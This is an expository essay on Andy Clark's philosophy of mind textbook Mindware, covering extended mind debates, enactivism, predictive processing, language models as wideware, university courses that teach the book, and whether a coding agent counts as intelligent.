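The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that Otto relies on his notebook but deny that this makes it part of his mind. They call that inference the "coupling-constitution fallacy". In a review of *The Extended Mind*, a 2010 essay collection that shares the article's title, Ramsey gives the example of a man chopping wood with an axe. The man and the axe constantly affect each other, but the axe isn't part of him.

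Clark replies that nobody thinks a notebook is cognitive by itself, only when it is coupled to a brain in the right way. As Ramsey says, this is uncharitable, because Adams and Aizawa argue that no amount of coupling is enough. A better reply is that the numbered argument starts from the notebook's having the same role as a memory, not from coupling, and an axe has no such role. But Ramsey points out that if humans had evolved a blender in the gut, we would count its blending as digestion, yet nobody thinks the blender in the kitchen is part of their digestive system. Clark could say that role defines belief but not digestion. That seems a fair answer for a functionalist, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts premise 1.

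Jerry Fodor attacks premise 3 in his 2009 London Review of Books review of Clark's later book *Supersizing the Mind*. He argues that the words in the notebook are about the museum only because Otto meant something when he wrote them, whereas Inga's memory is about the museum without anyone having to interpret it. Fodor calls Inga's kind of content "underived" and thinks only minds have it. He adds that Otto goes through an extra process, because he has to consult his notebook and needs ordinary inner memories to do that. Inga can't need a further memory to consult her memory, because consulting that one would require another, and so on without end.

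Adams and Aizawa had made a version of the point about content, and Clark answers it in "Memento's Revenge", his essay in the 2010 collection. Suppose someone pictures two overlapping circles to work out how two groups are related. The overlap means "members of both" only by convention, so its content is derived, but picturing the circles is surely part of thinking. On the extra process, Clark and Chalmers mention the robot in the *Terminator* films, whose memories appear as text in its field of vision. It would be odd to deny that these are memories just because the robot has to read them.

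These replies show that a thing can't be excluded from a mind just because its content is derived or has to be read. They don't show that a thing can be part of a mind when all its content comes from the rest of that mind. Clark accepts that the brain is in charge. In a passage that appears in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he writes that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". So he and Fodor agree about most of what happens when Otto looks up an address, but disagree about whether to call all of it Otto's mind.

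Ramsey takes up Robert Rupert's worry that the extended mind thesis only relabels things, because scientists would still have to distinguish the biological parts of a mind from the others. The multiplication example makes this worry hard to dismiss. Paper helps because, unlike biological memory, it keeps marks where they were written. A psychologist still has to find out what the brain and the page each contribute, whether or not the page counts as part of the mind. The label may matter more in ethics. If Clark and Chalmers are right, stealing Otto's notebook is closer to injuring him than to stealing his umbrella. But the claim about wideware doesn't depend on the claim about Otto, and it has much better evidence.

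### Enactivism

The second edition's chapter on enactivism covers philosophers who think even this picture puts too much machinery in the head. Enactivists start with how living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive. On this view, creatures give significance to their surroundings by trying to survive, and perception and thought develop out of that activity. Enactivists also treat seeing as something a creature does. A person sees a cup as having a back because she knows how it would look if she moved around it, and she doesn't need a finished inner picture of the cup. The most radical enactivists say that basic perception and action involve no internal representation at all.

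Clark agrees with much of this, but he keeps his action-oriented representations. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, describes the complaint against him that inner models put a "veil of representation" between a thinker and the world. The metaphor seems to assume what it should prove, that inner models hide the world. An inner state that helps someone catch a ball puts her in better contact with the ball. Enactivists have a stronger case when they ask what an inner model adds to an explanation that already describes the body and its skills. Clark's best answer is the theory he added at the end of the second edition.

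### The predictive brain

According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts what its senses are about to register. It works in a loop:

1. The brain uses a *generative model*, which says what sensory input to expect if the world is a certain way. Higher levels of the model deal with things like gates and people, and send predictions to lower levels, which deal with things like edges and colours.
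2. Each level compares the prediction with the signal it actually gets. The difference is the *prediction error*.
3. The brain gives each error a weight according to how reliable it takes the signal to be. Researchers call this *precision weighting*.
4. The brain then reduces the error, either by correcting the model or by acting so that the input comes to match the prediction.

Suppose a walker expects a gate to be 10 metres away, and her eyes put it at 14. Each figure comes with a variance, which measures how uncertain it is. If both uncertainties have the usual bell-curve shape, the best new estimate is

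$$\text{estimate}=\text{prior}+\frac{V_{\text{prior}}}{V_{\text{prior}}+V_{\text{reading}}}\,(\text{reading}-\text{prior})$$

On an unfamiliar path in clear daylight, the prior might have a variance of 4 and the reading a variance of 1. The error of 4 metres then gets a weight of 4/5, and the estimate moves to 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2. On a familiar path in fog, the variances might be reversed. The same error then gets a weight of 1/5, and the estimate moves to 10.8. So what she perceives depends heavily on how much she trusts her eyes relative to her expectations.

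The brain can also reduce prediction error through action. To raise an arm, it predicts the sensations of a raised arm. These differ at first from the sensations coming from the muscles, and reflexes move the arm until the two match. This works only if the brain temporarily gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is still hanging down. Otherwise it would correct the prediction, and the arm would stay put.

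The theory helps with two problems from earlier in the book. NETtalk needed someone to supply the correct sound for every letter, but a brain that predicts its next input gets the correct answer when that input arrives. And a model that can generate sensory patterns can presumably also do so when the eyes are shut, which would explain how someone can imagine a beach that isn't there without using sentence-like symbols.

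One objection to the theory that minds minimize prediction error is that a creature with such a mind should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that living things also predict being fed and warm, so staying in the room would soon produce a lot of error. Di Paolo and colleagues add that people enjoy reducing error faster than they expected to, which is why a Sudoku fan chooses puzzles that are neither trivial nor hopeless. This addition makes the theory more believable but also harder to test, because its supporters can now explain both seeking surprise and avoiding it.

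Some researchers want to keep the mathematics but drop Clark's emphasis on the brain. *A tale of two densities* defends an enactive reading of active inference, the version of the theory that covers action. It argues that people misunderstand the generative model when they treat active inference as just another theory of inference inside the brain. So even if the equations succeed, that wouldn't by itself settle Clark's argument with the enactivists.

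### How good is the evidence?

Michael Rescorla reviewed *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark's later book on the theory, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and thinks Clark overstates the case for it. There is good evidence that perception is roughly *Bayesian*, meaning that the brain combines prior expectations with sensory evidence according to their reliability. But using prediction error is only one way to do that. The walker could also get 13.2 by taking a weighted average, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14, without computing an error. An experiment in which people answered 13.2 would therefore support the Bayesian view without supporting predictive processing in particular. Rescorla says Clark acknowledges the distinction but in practice moves rather freely between evidence for the two views. He also finds few successful predictive models of the illusions and other effects that perceptual psychologists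 most want to explain.

Rescorla is harsher about movement. There are countless ways to move a finger to a lift button, and a theory of motor control should explain why people move as they do. On the leading rival theory, *optimal feedback control*, the motor system chooses the movement with the best expected balance between achieving the goal and saving energy. This explains why, when people repeatedly move a hand through a series of targets, its path varies more between the targets than near them, since correcting a harmless wobble would waste energy. On Clark's account, the hand follows the path that the brain predicts. This leaves open why the brain predicts that path rather than another, and why it doesn't correct every wobble.

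Clark answers, in a passage Rescorla quotes from the book, that the theory "shifts much of the burden onto the acquisition of those prior 'beliefs'". Clark calls this a bet, and thinks it worthwhile because the brain's architecture is well suited to learning such predictions. One could add that the brain might predict the hand's position exactly near a target and only loosely elsewhere, which would produce the right pattern of wobbles. But this would still not explain how the brain arrives at such convenient predictions, which was Rescorla's main complaint.

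### Prediction without action

Large language models also learn by predicting, but Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, says that they differ from the predictive brain because they can't act. Intervening in the world lets a creature learn which things cause others and which merely occur together. Clark sees his cat and his furniture together all the time, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. Text contains descriptions of actions and their results, which he calls a "verbal fossil trail", but a system that has only the text can't run experiments of its own.

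Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark, go further in *Generating meaning* (2024). They argue that a creature tests its model by intervening in the world, and that this is "essential to the development of genuine understanding". It's less clear that they are right, because records of experiments contain a lot of information about causes, and people learn most of what they know about volcanoes and viruses by reading. Clark can reply that readers understand those texts because they have pushed and dropped things themselves, but that may be true of humans and not of every possible learner.

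Later work has weakened the claim somewhat. In *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, three of the same researchers, allow that with large and varied enough data "agency may be unnecessary", though they still expect active learners to build better and more economical models. Kulveit argued in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models already fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, and that this loop might close. As of 2026, it largely has for software. Coding agents run the programs they write, read the error messages and try again, and developers also train models on the results of such attempts. These agents do intervene in their environment, but they act on files rather than the physical world.

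Clark also lists things that a closed loop wouldn't supply. Many human predictions are about thirst, hunger and other bodily states, and they matter because a person dies if these predictions go badly wrong. Here he comes close to the enactivists, but he doesn't say that a machine could never have such predictions. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent might have them if it treated the reduction of expected surprise as a norm of its own, but also raises the objection that such an agent might only be a model of something that cares what happens to it. This is much the same dispute as the one over Searle's simulated stomach, and the mathematics of prediction doesn't resolve it.

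### Chatbots as wideware

Clark's theory of tools makes him more welcoming of AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he says that building "hybrid thinking systems" is basic human nature, and that remembering this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. A chatbot clearly fits the definition of wideware, but it is less like Otto's notebook. The notebook contains what Otto once accepted and wrote down. A chatbot often produces an answer that its user has never seen and should check, so it would be strange to say that the user believed it all along.

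Could a language model have an extended mind of its own? In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy" by connecting a GPT-3.5 model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. For each question, an app finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model correctly explained the term "wideware" when it had the database, after saying it didn't know the word without it. But it could also explain the term without the database when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned the term in training.

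The paper treats this overlap as a minor problem, since someone who can do a sum mentally may still use paper. A bigger difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app looks things up for Digital Andy. The paper concludes that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though this is the lead author's view, and the three authors don't all agree on how much the difference matters. The objection doesn't apply to newer models, which control when they search.

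For people, the more pressing issue is how much of the work is left to the brain. Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when these become unavailable. *The extended hollowed mind* argues more specifically that calculators take over a fixed procedure, but language models can also take over weighing evidence and building an argument, which people need to practise in order to learn to reason. Neural constructivism makes this more worrying, because if children's brains grow to fit the tools around them, it matters what the tools leave for the child to do. A child with a chatbot only has to type in 46 × 73, while a child working it out on paper still has to know the times tables and carry the 4.

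## How has the book been taught, and what do teachers now add to it?

Clark wrote *Mindware* for students, and detailed course outlines from five universities show how teachers have used it. The outlines are too few to show how common the book is, but they do show how teachers have dealt with *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, which came to dominate AI while the second edition was on sale.

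A reading guide from UC San Diego covers chapters 8 and 9 of the first edition. It defines words such as "symbiosis", includes a question on why Clark calls the mind "leaky", and corrects a misprint. Page 158 had "within the benefits" of stable, centralized control instead of "without", which reversed the point. According to the guide, Clark thinks the answer to the big puzzle of cognitive science isn't inside the brain. That slightly overstates his view, since he also thinks that children's brains grow to suit the tools around them.

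In his Indiana University course *Philosophical Foundations of Cognitive Science*, Colin Allen (2014) used *Mindware* as a companion to the original papers. He required no textbook but recommended the part of the book that went with each paper. He paired Newell and Simon with section 2.1 and Searle's Chinese Room article with section 2.2, and arranged for Searle to visit the class the following week. One assignment was to explain functionalism to a sixth grader. For the final paper, students could choose a topic from the discussion sections of chapters 4 to 7, which suit this use because Clark wrote them as lists of open problems.

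Allen's 2014 outline mentions that AI had progressed much more slowly than people expected. That remark is now out of date, and Allen's reading lists had begun to change by 2018. For the class on connectionism, Allen (2016) assigned papers from 1991, 1998 and 2005 and suggested playing with a back-propagation simulator. Two years later, at the University of Pittsburgh, Allen (2018) added an encyclopedia article on deep learning as optional reading and required an unpublished paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. *Mindware* was optional in both years.

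MacLeod (2020) built a whole course, *CGSC 3004B*, around the second edition at Carleton University in Ottawa, and taught it at least once in each of the next four years. Redstone (2020) also required the book in another Carleton course, *Phil 3501*. By 2023, students in MacLeod's *Philosophy and Cognitive Science* were reading all eleven chapters in six weeks. Half of their grade came from short weekly papers summarising and criticising a reading.

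MacLeod spent the last few weeks of the course on experimental philosophy, in which researchers test how people react to thought experiments. This suits *Mindware*, because much of the argument about the Chinese Room depends on whose intuitions one trusts. MacLeod (2024) also assigned a 2022 piece by Clark alongside the chapter on prediction. But generative AI appears in that course outline only under plagiarism, where "unauthorized use" of tools like ChatGPT is an offence.

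### The Florida course

Buckner (2025) made *Mindware* the only required book in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, a spring course at the University of Florida. Students read chapters 1 to 9 and then chapter 11, with at least one article for each. Several of the articles are ones Clark discusses, so students can check whether he treats them fairly: Newell and Simon with chapter 2, Dennett's "Real Patterns" with chapter 3, Brooks with chapter 6, and van Gelder on the governor with chapter 7. With chapter 9, on the extended mind, they read Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of that idea.

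The article for chapter 11 is a less expected choice, a survey of research on delusions, which some supporters of predictive processing explain as a fault in precision weighting. If the walker's brain gave far too much weight to a foggy glimpse of the gate, she would see the gate metres from its usual place and might look for a reason why it had moved. A person whose brain keeps giving bad signals too much weight might end up believing very strange explanations.

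Buckner leaves out chapter 10, on enactivism. Brooks and van Gelder still give students a good idea of how someone might explain behaviour without inner models. But students miss the enactivists' own argument, which starts from how living things keep themselves alive, and they have a harder time seeing what Clark hoped the predictive brain would add to the debate.

After chapter 4, on connectionism, Buckner adds a week on deep learning and assigns his own article, "Deep Learning: A Philosophical Introduction". One week is enough because most of chapter 4 still applies. NETtalk had one hidden layer and fewer than 20,000 weights. Recent networks have dozens of layers and billions of weights, but researchers still train them with back-propagation.

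Much of what changed is how the layers connect. Take a *convolutional* network, the kind that first made deep learning famous for recognising images, and give it a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels:

1. Each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch, say 3 by 3 pixels, so it needs nine weights. A unit connected to the whole picture would need 10,000.
2. The network uses the same nine weights for every patch. If they pick out a vertical edge in one corner, they pick it out everywhere, and the network doesn't have to learn about edges again for each position.
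3. Other units pool the results from neighbouring patches, so that a small shift in the edge makes little difference.
4. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, and come to respond to corners, then to shapes, then to things like faces.

This interests philosophers because it may answer the old question of how a mind that has seen only particular cats arrives at a general idea of a cat. Each layer discards a little of what distinguishes one view of a cat from another.

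The order of the weeks also matters. In the book, robots and dynamical systems come soon after NETtalk, so a reader could easily conclude that the next step after simple networks was to give them bodies. Florida students study deep learning before they read about Brooks's robots, so they can ask why networks without bodies went on to do so well.

### Judging an AI system in class

Buckner's largest assignment, worth 30% of the grade, is a group project. Groups of three or four students choose a human capacity, such as memory, planning or emotional understanding, and assess how well a state-of-the-art AI system models it. Their verdict can be a "split decision". They present their findings for about half an hour, and each student then writes a five-page paper.

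Memory is a case where a split decision might be the right one. Buckner requires graduate students to read a paper by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly on why the brain has two learning systems. A neural network that learns something new very quickly tends to lose what it learned earlier, because the same weights store everything. On their theory, the brain avoids this because the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from many mixed examples.

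A language model has something like both fast and slow learning. Its weights change slowly in training, over a huge number of mixed examples, while whatever is in its prompt is available immediately. But in ordinary use the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model that summarises a letter today can't use it tomorrow unless someone saves the letter or some notes and puts them back in the prompt. The prompt also holds far more than human short-term memory does. People can keep only a handful of new items in mind, while a model can quote a sentence from a hundred pages back. A group could reasonably decide that the model captures the division between fast and slow learning, but not how the two work together or the limits of human memory.

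Another philosophy course, *Minds & Machines* (2026), has made a similar addition. Students read Searle and two chapters by Pylyshyn, then an introduction to language models by Raphaël Millière and Buckner. They also write an "LLM-interactive" paper.

### Reviews and rival books

Two journals reviewed the first edition soon after it came out. Brogaard (2002), *Andy Clark, Mindware*, is a six-page review in *Minds and Machines*. Laurence Goldstein's three-page review appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Cognition and Technology* (2002), which also contained an article by Clark.

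The praise on booksellers' pages comes from the publisher's publicity for Clark's second edition. In it, the philosopher Anthony Chemero calls the first edition "the go-to textbook for the philosophy of cognitive science", and Scott M. James says the book "has no equal". Publishers pick such quotations to sell books, so they are weak evidence of what the field thought. Chemero's prediction that Clark had "mapped out the debates of the next decade" was about half right. Philosophers kept arguing about extended minds and predictive brains, but they also argued a great deal about deep learning and then about language models, and no chapter title in the second edition mentions either.

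Clark could not have covered today's language models, which depend on a network design from 2017, three years after the book's copyright date. He had more opportunity to cover deep learning, which the book also leaves out, since a deep convolutional network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Other textbooks have filled part of the gap. Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science* has a chapter that runs from expert systems, which apply rules that programmers got from human experts, to deep learning. The chapter covers convolutional networks and *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The book also has chapters on brain imaging, emotion, and how people understand each other's minds, and Clark has no chapter on any of these. But Bermúdez's contents list has no heading on the extended mind or enactivism, so a student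 who used only that book might never read about Otto and his notebook.

Craver and Klein's *Mind Design III* has 24 chapters, including work by Turing, Newell and Simon, Searle, Dennett and Brooks, as well as Clark's "Whatever Next?", an article on the predictive brain. The newer pieces include Buckner on abstraction in deep networks, Melanie Mitchell on why AI is harder than people think, and Judea Pearl on what machine learning can't do without a model of causes. Pearl's topic is close to Clark's later complaint that language models can't run experiments. The collection leaves out Clark and Chalmers's article on the extended mind and van Gelder's article on the governor.

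Neither book's table of contents mentions language models, so a teacher who wants to cover them has to add material. With an anthology, she also has to connect the pieces herself. In *Mindware*, one author argues with everybody in turn, so a student can follow a single question, such as whether minds need inner representations, from chapter 2 to chapter 11. Buckner's reading list is more or less an anthology with *Mindware* assigned throughout, so it has some of the advantages of both.

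### A coding agent and Clark's three options

Clark separates the question of whether a system is a good model of *human* intelligence from the question of whether it has some intelligence of its own. Buckner's project addresses the first and leaves the second open. Coding agents are a good case for the second, since as of December 2026 they often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

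Suppose a company's billing program crashes every 29 February. The agent reads the code, runs it with that date and gets an error. It finds that the program dates the next yearly bill by adding 1 to the year, which gives a date that doesn't exist. It changes the rule to use 28 February instead, then runs the program again to check. Clark's three options for judging a case like this are to require human strategies, to wait for a better science of cognition, or to go by behaviour.

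If a real thinker has to use the same strategies as a human brain, whether the agent qualifies depends on how finely its work is described. Described coarsely, the agent did what a good programmer does: it reproduced the fault, guessed the cause, made a change and tested it. In finer detail, the two have much less in common. A programmer reads a few lines at a time and remembers the gist, while the model compares pieces of text across its whole prompt, in dozens of layers, for every word it writes. Someone who shares Clark's preference for fine-grained description would presumably say that the agent fails this test. Deep Blue was an easier case because it examined millions of chess positions a second, which no grandmaster does, however coarsely the work is described.

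That verdict seems unfair to the agent, because it only answers the Florida students' question, whether the agent works the way people do.

Waiting for a mature science gives no verdict in 2026, but researchers can already look inside the agent, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk. Suppose someone found a pattern of activity that was present for leap years and absent for other years, and that switching it off made the agent stop treating 29 February as a real date. That would be good evidence that the agent represents leap years and uses the representation. Nobody has an accepted theory of how many such states a thinker needs and how they have to fit together.

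The agent does well when judged by its behaviour. Clark asks for flexibility across many situations, which rules out Deep Blue because it could only play chess. The agent can fix the billing program, explain the fault to an accountant, and draft an apology to the customers. It can't carry a box upstairs, but neither can a paralysed person, who is no less intelligent for it, so lifting boxes seems the wrong thing to require. A fairer worry is that someone has to choose which situations count, and people will tend to choose ones that give the answer they already favour.

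Clark's reason for not relying on behaviour alone was the giant look-up table, but the agent isn't one. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 pieces of text, the number of possible prompts that are 1,000 pieces long is

$$50{,}000^{1000}\approx 10^{4699}$$

A network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) weights can store answers to at most a tiny fraction of these prompts, so it must produce the rest from something more general. Unlike Clark's look-up table, the agent also draws on its past. Training shaped its weights, and its repair depended on the error it had just seen. It could still share the table's fault to a lesser degree, for example by reciting a memorised solution to a well-known bug. Giving it bugs that nobody has written about would test for this.

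The agent therefore fails the requirement of human strategies, applied in fine detail, but passes the behavioural test, at least for work with text and files. More facts about the agent wouldn't end this disagreement, because the two sides could agree about everything it does and how it does it, and still disagree about whether thinking is a particular way of working or an ability that different ways of working can produce. A mature science might help by showing that brains and networks share some deeper organisation, or that flexible behaviour can come from processes that hardly anyone would call thought. Until then, the behavioural test has a practical advantage, since it is the only one of the three that clearly separates the coding agent from Deep Blue.
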